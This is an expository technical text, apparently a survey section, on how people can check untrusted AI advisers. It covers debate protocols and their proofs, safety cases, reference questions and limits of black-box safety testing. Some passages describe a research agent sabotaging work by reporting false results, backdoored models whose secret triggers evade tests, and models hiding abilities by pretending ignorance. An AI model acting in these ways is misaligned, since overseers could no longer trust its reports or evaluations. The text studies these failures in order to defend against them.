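For scoring, "true" counts as 1 and "false" as 0. If the estimator said 30% and the result is true, the adviser gains 0.7 for having said "too low", loses 0.7 for "too high", and scores 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the adviser gains. Each round counts for more than the one before, so the person's judgment at the end carries the most weight.

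### Why hiding the flaw stops working

Suppose an argument's conclusion depends on all 100 of its steps being true, but exactly one is false and neither side knows which. Both sides know that the conclusion is false, so the estimator gives it a probability of 0. It gives each step a probability of 99%, linked so that exactly one step comes out false in every draw. The conclusion then fails every time, as the estimator predicted, and the adviser gains nothing. If the steps were drawn independently, all 100 would come out true 37% of the time, and an adviser that had claimed that 0 was too low would gain.

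The adviser now has to choose a step and say whether 99% is too low or too high. If it says "too low", it gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is true and loses 0.99 in the remaining case, so its average gain is zero. The average is also zero if it says "too high". If it had admitted at the start that the conclusion was false, it would have earned the opening reward.

The flaws in other arguments are hidden less evenly, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that for every adviser, there is an estimator whose probabilities the adviser can't, on average, tell apart from the truth. The proof starts with an estimator that treats every combination of answers as equally likely, then adjusts the estimates to remove each pattern the adviser could exploit. The number of adjustments is on the order of 4^q/δ², where q is the number of sub-claims in each split and δ is the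 advantage that the adviser keeps. With ten sub-claims, 4^q is about a million, so the adviser can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. Each adjustment also uses the true answers, which nobody has, so the proof shows that a good estimator exists and isn't too large, but not how to find it.

The estimator also has to know what the adviser knows. If the adviser knew that step 37 was false and the estimator gave it a 99% probability of being true, the adviser could gain 0.99 by choosing that step and saying "too high", even though this would expose a flaw in its own argument. A reader raised this problem on the online forum where Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Irving replied that the adviser and estimator should be the same model or similar ones, and that the estimator should be able to see the adviser's reasoning or context. He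 expects the protocol to fail if the adviser is a stronger or very different model.

### Why some true arguments lose

An honest adviser can beat a dishonest estimator, but only with the right kind of argument. Suppose everyone agrees to accept the claim that a statistical assumption is justified if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are sound and support it, and 66 papers meet both conditions. The adviser splits the claim once, into one sub-claim per paper. The opening reward is 1/16, the draws in step 4 have a weight of 1/4, and the person's judgment has full weight.

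An honest estimator gives the claim a probability of 100% and loses only the opening reward, about 0.06. A dishonest estimator could say 0% to avoid paying it, but would then have to give probabilities for the papers:

- If these are accurate, the draws show a majority. The adviser has called 0% too low, so it gains 0.25.
- If they are low enough that the draws never show a majority, at least 17 of the 66 supporting papers come out false each time. At least one of the 66 must therefore have a probability of about 74% or less. The adviser chooses that paper, a person confirms that it supports the assumption, and the adviser gains at least 0.25.

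Either way, the lie costs the estimator at least four times as much as honesty.

Suppose instead that only 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, which still makes the claim true. The estimator again gives the claim a probability of 0%. It gives each of the 50 papers a 98% probability of supporting the assumption, linked so that exactly one of them fails to do so in every draw. Every draw then has 49 supporting papers, which is consistent with the 0% estimate. Whichever of the 50 the adviser chooses, the estimate is off by 0.02, so the adviser gains only 0.02. The estimator does better by lying than by giving up the opening reward, and the adviser gains little more from a true claim than from a false one.

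The second argument lacks what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call *stability*. An argument is stable with factor ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρ × ε. The factor is just under 4 with 66 supporting papers but rises to 50 with 50 papers, because errors of 2% can then change the conclusion's probability from 1 to 0. The designers could adjust the payoffs to suit a factor of 50, but the opening reward would fall to 1/2,500, and training would need far more debates to detect it.

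A dishonest adviser gains nothing from an unstable argument, because the proof that lying doesn't help does not assume the argument is stable. The stability condition only determines which true claims an honest adviser can defend.

### The correction of July 2026

The main theorem in the first version of the paper, published in June 2025, contained an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected it in July 2026, in a version that also changes the definition of stability. The original definition considered only errors that stayed below ε for each sub-claim, regardless of the answers to earlier ones. Such errors behave much like independent mistakes, which would almost never overturn a majority of 66 papers out of 99. If each supporting paper independently had a 4% chance of coming out false, the probability of 17 or more doing so, enough to overturn the majority, would be less than one in a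 billion.

But the estimator's errors can be linked. For example, 17 of the 66 papers, chosen at random, could fail together in 15.5% of draws, with none failing in the rest. Each paper's overall probability would still be wrong by only about 4%, but the probability of the conclusion would be wrong by 15.5%. The corrected definition limits only the overall probability of each sub-claim, so it takes linked errors into account. The original theorem required errors to shrink from each level of the argument to the next. They can now grow by a factor of ρ at each level, and the honest adviser's guaranteed reward shrinks by the same factor.

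### Choosing one sub-claim at random

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same kind of argument. The opponent no longer estimates any probabilities:

1. The adviser splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true and which are false. These answers must support the claim.
2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the answers. If the result is above an agreed limit, the adviser loses.
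3. Otherwise, the opponent picks one sub-claim at random, and the debate continues with that one.
4. After an agreed number of levels, a person judges the last sub-claim, and the adviser wins if its answer was right.

Suppose the adviser says that two thirds of 99 papers support the assumption, when in fact fewer than half do. The adviser has named 66 papers, but at most 49 support the assumption, so at least 17 of its answers are lies. Even if the opponent knows nothing about the papers, it can pick one of the 66 at random and find a lie with probability at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4.

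If the adviser says that 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, a single lie may create a false majority. The opponent would have to check all 50 papers to be sure of finding it. If the limit is 4, the adviser therefore loses at step 2, whether or not its claim is true.

The measure in step 2 is called *fractional block sensitivity*. To calculate it, the opponent gives each sub-claim a weight, so that every set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight of all the sub-claims that meets this condition. When the adviser names 66 papers, it takes 17 errors among them to reverse the conclusion, so a weight of 1/17 each is enough. The total is 66/17, or about 3.9, and it approaches 4 as the number of papers grows if the adviser still names two thirds of them. When the adviser names 50, any one error among them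 reverses the conclusion, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 50. The other papers need no weight, because errors about them would only make the majority larger.

The opponent can also use the weights to pick a sub-claim at random, with probability equal to its weight divided by the total. If the conclusion is false, the opponent then picks a false answer with probability at least 1 divided by the sensitivity. The sensitivity equals the factor ρ in the corrected definition of stability, so both protocols work for the same arguments.

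In a debate with several levels, the opponent has to pick a false answer at every level. With five levels and a sensitivity of 4, the chance of picking one every time is at least 1 in 4⁵, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,070 debates are enough to catch a false claim 95% of the time, and each debate takes at most one human judgment. If each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, the bottom level of the full tree has 99⁵ judgments, or about 9.5 billion. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras's 2023 protocol would need only one human judgment, but the debaters would have to work through all 9.5 billion answers. If all 99 sub-claims have to be true at every level, the sensitivity is 99 and the new protocol saves nothing.

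Very little of the opponent's work in this protocol requires an adviser. For a rule as simple as a majority vote, the verifier's own computer could calculate the weights and make the random choices. A single adviser would then face random checks, much as in the protocols for robust computations. The parties must still agree on how the sub-claims determine the claim, and a person must be able to confirm that each split is valid.

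### A limit on all such protocols

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better than theirs. If every split in an argument with d levels has a sensitivity of at least ρ, a checker that errs with probability at most ε on both true and false claims needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d judgments. With five levels, a sensitivity of 4 and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 922 judgments, compared with about 3,070 for their protocol.

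In the proof, a dishonest adviser spreads its lies as thinly as possible. If it makes a random quarter of its supporting answers false at each level, the lie has only about a 1 in 1,024 chance of changing any particular judgment at the bottom. A checker that asks for a few dozen judgments will usually get the same answers as if the claim were true. This holds even if an honest opponent helps the checker and both can see the whole tree and choose each question based on earlier answers. The limit applies to the total number of judgments, including those the opponent obtains for itself as well as those a person gives during the debate, so the 2023 protocol doesn't break it.

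The proof assumes that all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different. It also assumes that the parties can learn a judgment only by asking for it, so they can't use information about how people reach their judgments. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could adapt the methods behind IP = PSPACE to human judgment, but they leave open whether relaxing this assumption in another way would help.

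### One claim or an average

Prover-estimator debate gives an adviser guarantee, meaning that if training succeeds, the adviser correctly answers most questions from some distribution. The result of a single debate doesn't reliably show whether a particular answer is right, but the average reward can show whether training has worked, because it stays below a known level if the adviser is often wrong. The protocol of Li and colleagues gives a claim guarantee, since it ensures a minimum chance of catching each false claim, whatever the adviser does.

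The two protocols also have different training requirements. The theorem about prover-estimator debate describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other then finds its best response. For every dishonest adviser there is an estimator that beats it, but different advisers may require different estimators. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the adviser. In the newer protocol, honesty is a *dominant strategy*, the best choice whatever the other side does. The opponent follows the same procedure against every adviser. Li and colleagues argue that this makes training much more stable, though their paper is purely theoretical. A dishonest adviser could also win more than 99% of five-level debates, so it would take thousands of debates in training to reveal that lying loses more often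 than honesty.

### Whether fragile arguments deserve suspicion

Both teams defend the rule against fragile arguments much as Chen and colleagues defend robustness, by arguing that human judgments are often uncertain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that researchers who combine the results of many studies routinely drop each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes. They also give the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. A reviewer who can't find a bug may still doubt the code, and the system can respond with many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them.

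This is persuasive for scientific evidence and software tests, where an honest adviser can often add more support. It is less persuasive for a proof in which each step is clear but all of them are necessary, or for the claim that all 400 clauses of a contract are enforceable.

An adviser can make an argument more stable by supporting each judgment with several independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. But ten papers that rely on the same faulty survey are only one piece of evidence. The protocol doesn't check independence, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that if the evidence isn't independent, the vote may no longer give the right answer. In that case, the independence assumption affects safety as well as usefulness.

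The adviser must also know the answer to every sub-claim it uses. Irving explained in the forum discussion that, without this condition, one could encode any claim as a polynomial, as in sum-check, and treat the polynomial's values at other points as many independent pieces of evidence. The argument would be stable, but the adviser could not compute those values.

Barnes, who with Christiano described obfuscated arguments, praised the technical work but didn't think it "should be a substantial update" on whether obfuscation is a problem. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute asked why not, given that obfuscated arguments now affect only completeness. Barnes replied that she had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem, because a judge can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples in the original post.

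Irving agreed with her first comment, and the later limit supports her position. It shows that, as long as human judgment is a black box, a better protocol can't let people check highly sensitive arguments with little effort. The remaining empirical question is how often true claims have short, stable arguments that the adviser understands. Barnes thought that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on independent lines of evidence. Pfau suggested testing questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, when the debaters can see the proof and the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different but correct proof, so the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau couldn't say what independent evidence for that would look like.

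### Using the guarantee in a safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show where such a theorem might be useful. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause serious harm where its developer plans to use it. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The argument has four parts:

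1. Training has brought the agent close to the best strategy in the debate game.
2. An agent that plays this way gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate low while the company uses the agent.
4. Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

Prover-estimator debate supports the second part. The team imagines a computation that expands every sub-claim and has a simulated human judge assess each one at the bottom. Running it would take far too much compute, so the debate has to approximate its answers. The argument must be stable so that the approximation doesn't change the answers, but Buhl and colleagues leave the space for evidence of stability blank. When an argument is unstable, they expect the protocol to return no answer, which is safe but unhelpful.

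An average guarantee is enough only because of the fourth part. The agent works in an offline data centre that the company resets after each task, so a few wrong answers should do little damage. If one wrong answer could be disastrous, a low average error rate would not be enough.

### An attempt to train the debaters

The first part of the safety case assumes that training can find good strategies. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models to play prover-estimator debate. They started with two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a model with about a billion parameters, and gave them multiple-choice questions about passages, often several thousand words long. The adviser split the claim that a particular answer was correct into smaller claims, the estimator gave each a probability, and the adviser chose which one to debate next. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash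 2.0, replaced the human judge.

Training ran for up to 100 iterations. Each iteration updated the estimator to make its probabilities more accurate, and every fifth also updated the adviser by reinforcement learning. Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60%, the adviser's average reward was mostly negative, and the adviser's behaviour hardly changed from the original model's. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better, and the larger one took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, although it was given the passage.

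Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may not reach an equilibrium that is good in theory, and they attribute the failure to structural causes rather than scale, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The models were small, the debates had few levels, and the training didn't directly reward sensible splits, so the adviser rarely produced the kind of argument that the theorem is about. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator for accuracy rather than on the game's payoffs. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses, and that they included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol is difficult to train with small models, but it doesn't test whether the protocol defeats obfuscated arguments.

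## How many outside facts are needed to turn consistency into truth

Each debate in these protocols ends with a person judging one sub-claim without relying on either adviser. A verifier who questions a single adviser also needs answers that don't depend on that adviser, because a consistent account can still be false. She can ask *reference questions*, whose answers she already knows. The number she needs depends on how much the false accounts she hasn't ruled out differ from the truth, and on whether her questions cover the points where they differ.

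### When 20 known answers are enough

The linearity test showed that the adviser's answers about the lamp with 20 switches were close to one of 1,048,576 possible wirings. Any two wirings disagree on half of all settings, so if the verifier looks at the lamp in one randomly chosen setting, a given false wiring has an even chance of matching what she sees. The chance that it matches in all of k random settings is 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a thousand for ten settings and less than one in a million for 20.

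This assumes that the adviser chooses a wiring before it learns which settings she has seen. If it already knows those settings, it can search for a false wiring that fits them all. With 27 random settings, the search has less than a 1% chance of succeeding, because each of the 1,048,575 false wirings fits all 27 with probability 2⁻²⁷.

If she can choose the settings, she needs only 20 observations. She raises each switch by itself and sees whether the lamp comes on. Nineteen observations can't always be enough, because 19 yes-or-no results can distinguish at most half of the possible wirings. Twenty facts settle over a million answers because the values of a linear function depend so closely on each other.

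### When the known answers are all easy ones

Now suppose that switches 16 to 20 are behind a locked panel, and that the verifier has seen the lamp only with all five down. Even if she has seen all 32,768 settings of the other 15 switches, she knows which of those 15 are live but nothing about the locked five, so 32 wirings fit everything she has seen. For any setting with a locked switch up, the lamp is on under 16 of these wirings and off under the other 16.

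Her known settings span 15 of the 20 dimensions, and each missing dimension doubles the number of linear functions that fit them. A dishonest adviser could answer all 32,768 reference questions correctly and still be wrong about half of all settings. Five more observations, one for each locked switch, would expose the adviser.

For the same reason, knowing the answers to easy reference questions may not settle hard ones. The verifier usually knows the answers to questions that people can judge, and the hard questions may depend on something that makes no difference in the easy ones. An adviser's answers about 10,000 pairs of drugs might provide no information about a reaction that occurs only when three drugs are combined. The human simulator is an extreme case, since it answers correctly whenever a person watching the video would.

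The locked switches are also an extreme case, because their wiring is unrelated to that of the others. An adviser that does well on easy questions will often do fairly well on harder ones. But the verifier can't test this with her easy questions, so she needs some other reason to believe it.

### Self-correction

Even when random reference questions show that an adviser is nearly always right, it may be wrong on the question the verifier cares about. For some problems she can get around this. Suppose a program multiplies large numbers modulo N (keeping only the remainder after dividing by N) and is right for 99% of pairs. She needs the product of x and y, but the program may always get that pair wrong.

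1. She splits x at random into two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that add up to x modulo N, and splits y into y₁ and y₂ in the same way.
2. She asks the program for the four products x₁y₁, x₁y₂, x₂y₁ and x₂y₂.
3. She adds the four answers. If all of them are right, the sum is xy.

Each of the four pairs is random on its own, so the program has a 1% chance of getting it wrong. The chance that all four answers are right is at least 96%. If she repeats the procedure five times with fresh splits and takes the majority result, she gets the right product more than 99.9% of the time.

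Computer scientists call this *self-correction*. The verifier did something similar with the lamp when she recovered its state at one setting from the answers at two random ones. Self-correction turns an adviser guarantee into a claim guarantee. To support the 99% figure with 95% confidence, she can work out 299 random products herself and check that the program's answers match. Those 299 facts then let her rely on the program for any pair.

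The program must not adapt its answers to earlier questions, and the verifier must be able to rewrite her question as a few random ones. Multiplication problems can be rewritten this way, but nobody knows how to turn the question of whether clause 212 is enforceable into questions about random clauses. Bob, who had only a benchmark score to support the answer 42, could use self-correction only if his algebra problem could also be rewritten as random ones.

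### Interactive proofs of proximity

An adviser can also help the verifier decide which facts to look up. Suppose an election office claims that its register of a million entries contains each of a million voter numbers exactly once. The verifier can look up any entry, but she has time for only a few. If 1% of the numbers are missing and another 1% appear twice, she would have to read about 17,300 random entries to have a 95% chance of seeing both copies of some number.

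If she has an adviser, she can draw a voter number at random, ask where it is in the register, and look up that entry. If the number is missing, the adviser can't name an entry that contains it. Each question therefore has a 1% chance of exposing the false claim, and 299 questions have a 95% chance.

This is a simple *interactive proof of proximity*, the tool that Chen, Kalai and Xi used to check long records of human judgments. As in their protocol, she can expect to catch only records that are far from satisfying the claim, so a register with one duplicate would nearly always pass.

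Chen and colleagues point out that the definition gives the verifier reliable access to the record. In the example, she reads the entries herself. If the office read them to her over the telephone, it could claim to find a missing number anywhere it liked. The few entries she reads are her outside facts, and without them the adviser's directions would be useless.

### Checking a learned model

Someone who buys a trained model often can't choose which facts to look up. She may have only a random sample of cases with known outcomes. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, ask whether checking a model can take fewer such examples than training one.

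Suppose a bank buys a rule for predicting which borrowers will default. The seller claims that the rule's error rate is within ε of the best possible for rules of an agreed kind. A proof that the seller ran the training program correctly wouldn't establish this claim, because the training data could have been skewed.

If the bank already knows that some rule of the agreed kind is almost always right, it can check the seller's rule just by measuring its error rate. This takes on the order of 1/ε² labelled examples, however many rules there are to choose from. Learning a good rule takes on the order of d/ε examples, where d is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of cases that rules of this kind can label in every possible way. Because d can be arbitrarily large, learning can take far more examples than checking.

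Usually no rule is almost always right. If the seller's rule is wrong 10% of the time, the bank can measure that, but it can't tell whether a much better rule exists. The seller can help by showing that all the agreed rules must make errors. Suppose these rules predict default for anyone whose debt ratio is at or above some cutoff, and the seller's cutoff is 0.4. Among all borrowers, 5% have ratios below 0.4 but default anyway, and another 5% have ratios of 0.4 or more but repay. A cutoff of 0.4 or higher is wrong about everyone in the first group, and a lower cutoff is wrong about everyone in the second, so every cutoff is wrong at least 5% of the time. The seller's rule therefore makes at most twice as many errors as the best one. The bank needs only a fixed number of examples to confirm the two percentages.

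If the rule has a separate cutoff for each of d regions, the seller can supply this evidence for every region. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the bank can check it all with roughly √d examples, while learning the rule takes roughly d. For 10,000 regions, that is about 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The bank needs so few because it checks a claimed pattern of errors across regions without measuring any one region accurately. If the errors were concentrated in far fewer regions than the seller claims, too many of the bank's examples would share a region. Such coincidences begin to appear after about √d examples, just as shared birthdays appear in fairly small groups.

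The bank needs fewer examples because the seller helps. The team also proves that, without the seller, the bank would need nearly d examples to learn a rule with at most twice the best error rate, or to estimate the best error rate.

However, the team constructs another family of rules in which checking takes about as many examples as learning, even if the seller has unlimited access to the data. The best rule in this family depends on how common each of about d² kinds of case is, and the buyer needs roughly d examples to find out enough about these frequencies. Later work, including *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), extends the positive results to more families, and *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) relates this kind of checking to testing whether examples come from a claimed distribution.

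One of the protocols of Goldwasser and colleagues uses reference questions directly. It applies to functions that are weighted sums of a few parities. Each parity, like the lamp, depends on whether an odd number of certain switches are up. A standard algorithm can find the relevant parities, but only if it can choose the settings at which it gets the function's value, and the verifier has values only at random settings. So she has the adviser answer the algorithm's questions, and she arranges them so that she already knows the answers to a random subset from her own examples. The adviser can't tell which answers she knows, so it risks being caught whenever it lies, however much computing power it has. This avoids the problem of the locked switches, where an adviser could tell from the setting alone whether the verifier knew the answer.

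### Judging an adviser by its record

Many users have no protocol of this kind and can only look at how often an adviser has been right. An adviser that is wrong on one question in 10,000 will pass 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time, and the verifier needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of finding an error. If she runs 1,000 tests and finds no errors, she has good evidence only that the error rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 errors in a million uses.

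Even that conclusion assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as she did. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that misbehaves only on certain inputs, called *triggers*, which are rare in tests but may be common in use. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested almost entirely without snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

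Let ε be the share of triggers among test questions and δ their share in use. Let L be the extra harm on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical answers except on triggers. After m random tests, whatever method the tester uses to estimate the average harm in use, her expected error for at least one of the two models is no less than

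(δL/4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ.

If triggers appear in one test question in 10,000 but in half of all uses, the extra harm is 1, and 1,000 tests are run, this comes to 0.11. The reason is that the two models produce the same results unless a test hits a trigger, so without a hit, no analysis of those results can distinguish them.

The theorem assumes that the tester draws her questions at random and has no examples from actual use. A tester who suspected a problem with snow could test the car in snow. Srivastava also acknowledges that the theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show that ordinary trained models have such triggers.

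His second bound, for testers who choose each question in light of earlier answers, is weak. It says the error is at least (εL/4)(1 − mε), which is about 0.00002 with the same numbers, and an error that small would hardly matter. In the proof, he scatters the triggers at random so that no clever choice of question can find them, but this also makes them as rare in use as in testing.

Srivastava assumes that someone holds a secret key for producing triggers, so that they can be common in use but impossible to find in tests. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, a tester with limited computing power then can't distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one, even if every question in actual use is a trigger. The tester must also be unable to compute the function that the model uses to recognise triggers, or she could make some herself. A deliberately planted backdoor with an accomplice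 outside the model is a serious threat, but most mistakes by an AI adviser don't involve one.

### What access to internals changes

A tester who can read a model's internal activations might detect a trigger mechanism without setting it off. Srivastava presents a theorem about a probe that reports, with some errors, whether the mechanism is active. The theorem gives a sufficient number of samples, which depends on the probe's accuracy and not on how rare the triggers are in tests.

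This comparison makes the probe look more useful than it is, because the tester who has it also receives questions from actual use, which the other testers did not. If a tester without a probe had such questions and could score the answers, she could estimate the average harm to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, from 738 questions. Srivastava's formula gives a figure of about 62,000 questions when the probe is right 90% of the time.

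The proof also contains an error. Its formula for correcting the probe's mistakes fails when triggers are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is a trigger, the probe is right 90% of the time, and the harm is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. The formula then gives an average harm on triggers of about 0.01, when the true average is 1. Access to internals may still be very useful, but this theorem doesn't establish how much it helps.

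*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) identifies a limit that applies to both questions and probes. If a test requires different answers to two inputs and the model gives them, the tester learns that the model can tell the inputs apart. If the model gives the same answer to both, it may be unable to tell them apart or may be pretending. A strong chess program could play exactly the moves that a weak one would, and no opponent could tell the difference from the games. Tests of behaviour can therefore establish a minimum for what a model can distinguish, but not a maximum. A probe has the same problem if it gives the same reading for two internal states that the model distinguishes.

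To pretend to know less than it does, the model must know how the tester perceives its answers and be able to compute the right imitation. Mahran's theory doesn't address how hard that is. But the limit matters whenever an adviser says "I don't know", because reference questions can catch an adviser that claims to know more than it does but can't establish that an adviser is ignorant. A safety argument based on a model's inability to do something dangerous therefore has to assume that the model wasn't hiding the ability.

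### When unlimited facts are not enough

A verifier who checks weather forecasts gets a new outside fact every day. Even as these facts accumulate, it is surprisingly difficult for her to tell whether a forecaster who gives probabilities knows anything about the weather.

A popular test is *calibration*. It should have rained on about 30% of the days on which the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other figure. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give the example of weather that alternates between dry and wet. A forecaster who says 50% every day is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly predicts each day with certainty. A forecaster who says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet one fails the test, although her forecasts are far more useful than a constant 50%.

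In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass the calibration test, whatever the weather does, by choosing her forecasts partly at random. An ignorant forecaster can also pass some more demanding tests. *Testable Forecasts* (Pomatto, 2019) describes one in which the forecaster announces the probability of every possible sequence of weather, and passes if she gave the sequence that occurred a higher probability than a fixed benchmark did. Over 20 days, there are 1,048,576 possible sequences of wet and dry days. An ignorant forecaster can pick one at random, with equal probability, and declare it impossible. For the rest, she copies the benchmark, raising each probability slightly so that the total is still 1. She fails only if the sequence she picked occurs, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

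Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, proved that the problem is general. Take any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of days and passes an informed forecaster at least 95% of the time, whatever the true probabilities are. Some ignorant forecaster can pass it at least 95% of the time too, on every possible sequence of weather. The proof treats the test as a game:

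1. Nature chooses the probability of rain on each day, given the weather so far. The forecaster chooses a forecasting method, and wins if her forecasts pass the test.
2. Suppose that Nature had to reveal its choice before the forecaster moved. She could simply announce the same probabilities. She would then be an informed forecaster and would pass at least 95% of the time.
3. Nature can't prevent this by choosing among several sets of probabilities at random. Such a lottery amounts to another set of probabilities, which she could announce instead.
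4. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference in a game like this if both sides can randomise. The forecaster therefore has a randomised method that passes at least 95% of the time even when she moves first, without knowing anything about Nature's choice.

Keeping the test secret doesn't help. Foster and Vohra explain that the forecaster can treat a secret test as a random choice among known tests, and that the same theorem applies to that mixture.

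The theorem doesn't apply to the lamp. Even an informed forecaster may be unable to give a better forecast than 50%, so a fair test has to accept that forecast. An adviser that knows the wiring can give a definite answer to every question, so the verifier can reject any answer that isn't definite. Step 3 then fails, because a lottery over several wirings isn't itself a wiring. The theorem is a problem for advice about uncertain matters, such as whether a merger will succeed, but not for questions that an informed adviser could answer with certainty.

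### Ways around the theorem

Pomatto shows that the verifier can do better if she knows something about how the outcomes arise. Suppose she knows that the chance of rain is the same every day and doesn't depend on the weather on other days. The forecaster then has to name a single figure, which the verifier can compare with how often it rains. In general, her knowledge rules out some sets of probabilities and permits others, and a suitable test exists exactly when some weighted average of the permitted sets is very different from every permitted set. Olszewski and Sandroni's *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests* (2008) shows that some restrictions don't help, including many that permit every average of the sets they permit. The restriction is itself an outside fact, and if the verifier is wrong about it, she may reject a forecaster who is right.

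The verifier could also ask for more than daily forecasts. Shmaya (2008) proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass essentially any test that uses only the forecasts she actually makes and the outcomes. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) constructs a test that such a forecaster can't be sure of passing. The test requires her to state her whole theory in advance, including what she would predict after weather that never occurs. But the verifier may have to wait a very long time for the result. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) proved that an ignorant forecaster can delay rejection for any number of days she chooses in advance.

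Sandroni's proof also places no limit on the forecaster's computing power, a gap that Fortnow and Vohra have studied. The theorem can fail when that power is limited, as the following example shows. If 1 stands for rain and 0 for a dry day, the first 2,048 days might spell out a number that is the product of two large primes. If the next 1,024 days spell out the smaller prime, the verifier rejects any forecaster whose daily forecasts gave that stretch a combined probability below 5%. She rejects an informed forecaster at most 5% of the time, because rejection requires an event that had less than a 5% chance. An ignorant forecaster who could reliably pass would have a way of finding the prime factors of large numbers, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Real weather doesn't spell out prime factors, so the example doesn't give the verifier a practical test.

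Comparing two forecasters is more promising. Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, propose that the verifier look at all the days on which one forecaster said 40% and the other said 30%. It can't have rained on both 40% and 30% of those days, so if they keep disagreeing like this, at least one of them will fail. An informed forecaster always passes in the long run, whatever the other one does. An ignorant forecaster tested alongside an informed one fails for all but a small set of possible laws governing the weather. However, Olszewski and Sandroni warn that a set can be small in the technical sense used here and still have a high probability of containing what actually happens.

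As in debate, this guarantee depends on one of the two forecasters being informed. If neither is, at least one of them will usually fail a stricter version of the comparison, but some informed forecasters will fail it too. The stricter version also requires the ignorant forecasters to make their random choices independently. Two copies of one model with the same random seed could give identical forecasts every day, leaving the verifier no disagreements to examine.

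## What happens when the person checking makes mistakes

A verifier can misread the weather record when testing a forecaster, compare the wrong two entries in a timetable, or misjudge a clause. In most theorems about interactive proofs, the verifier is a program that never makes mistakes. Zhang and colleagues, who devised the conference timetable example, replace the program with a person who makes mistakes and has time for only a limited number of checks.

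### Two guarantees for a fallible checker

In their model, the adviser has unlimited computing power and the claim stays fixed throughout the review. Two numbers describe each check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly.
- c is the lowest chance that she carries it out correctly.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that she gets wrong. It then fails only if she does the check properly and the check exposes the error, which happens with probability at least c(1 − q). It therefore passes with probability at most p = 1 − c(1 − q).

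The person checking keeps a score that starts at 1 and divides it by p each time the claim passes a check. If she is willing to accept a false claim 5% of the time, she accepts the claim once the score reaches 20. She rejects it as soon as it fails a check, or if she runs out of checks before the score reaches 20.

The first guarantee is that a false claim reaches a score of 20 with probability at most 5%. Suppose its score is 4 and p is 0.8. The next check raises the score to 5 with probability at most 0.8 and otherwise ends the review with a score of 0, so the new score is at most 4 on average. A score that starts at 1 and never rises on average has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, because a higher chance would bring its average above 1.

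This argument works even if the checks aren't independent, as long as p is a valid bound for the next check whatever has happened so far. The person can therefore choose each question in light of earlier replies. But she may not know q for a question she has just thought of, because the adviser's replies may have led her towards a harmless one.

Zhang and colleagues get around this by mixing two kinds of question. In each round, with a probability fixed beforehand, she asks about a requirement drawn at random from the full list. Otherwise she follows up whatever looks suspicious. The adviser sees the question but not how she chose it, so it can't save its careful answers for the random ones. The calculation of q counts only the random questions, which makes the review much longer. The organiser who checks correctly nine times in ten needed 332 random checks for a timetable with 100 requirements.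 If only a fifth of her questions are random, she needs 1,663 questions in total.

The second guarantee is a lower bound on the chance that a true claim is accepted. Let a be the lowest chance that an honest adviser gives an adequate reply, and suppose that K passes are enough for acceptance. The bound is then (a × c)ᴷ, because the claim is accepted if the adviser replies adequately and the person checks correctly in all K rounds. For the timetable that needs 332 passes, the bound is less than one in a quadrillion, even if the adviser always replies adequately. The actual chance could be far higher, since not every mistake makes a sound requirement look broken, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

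### A timetable with 50 requirements

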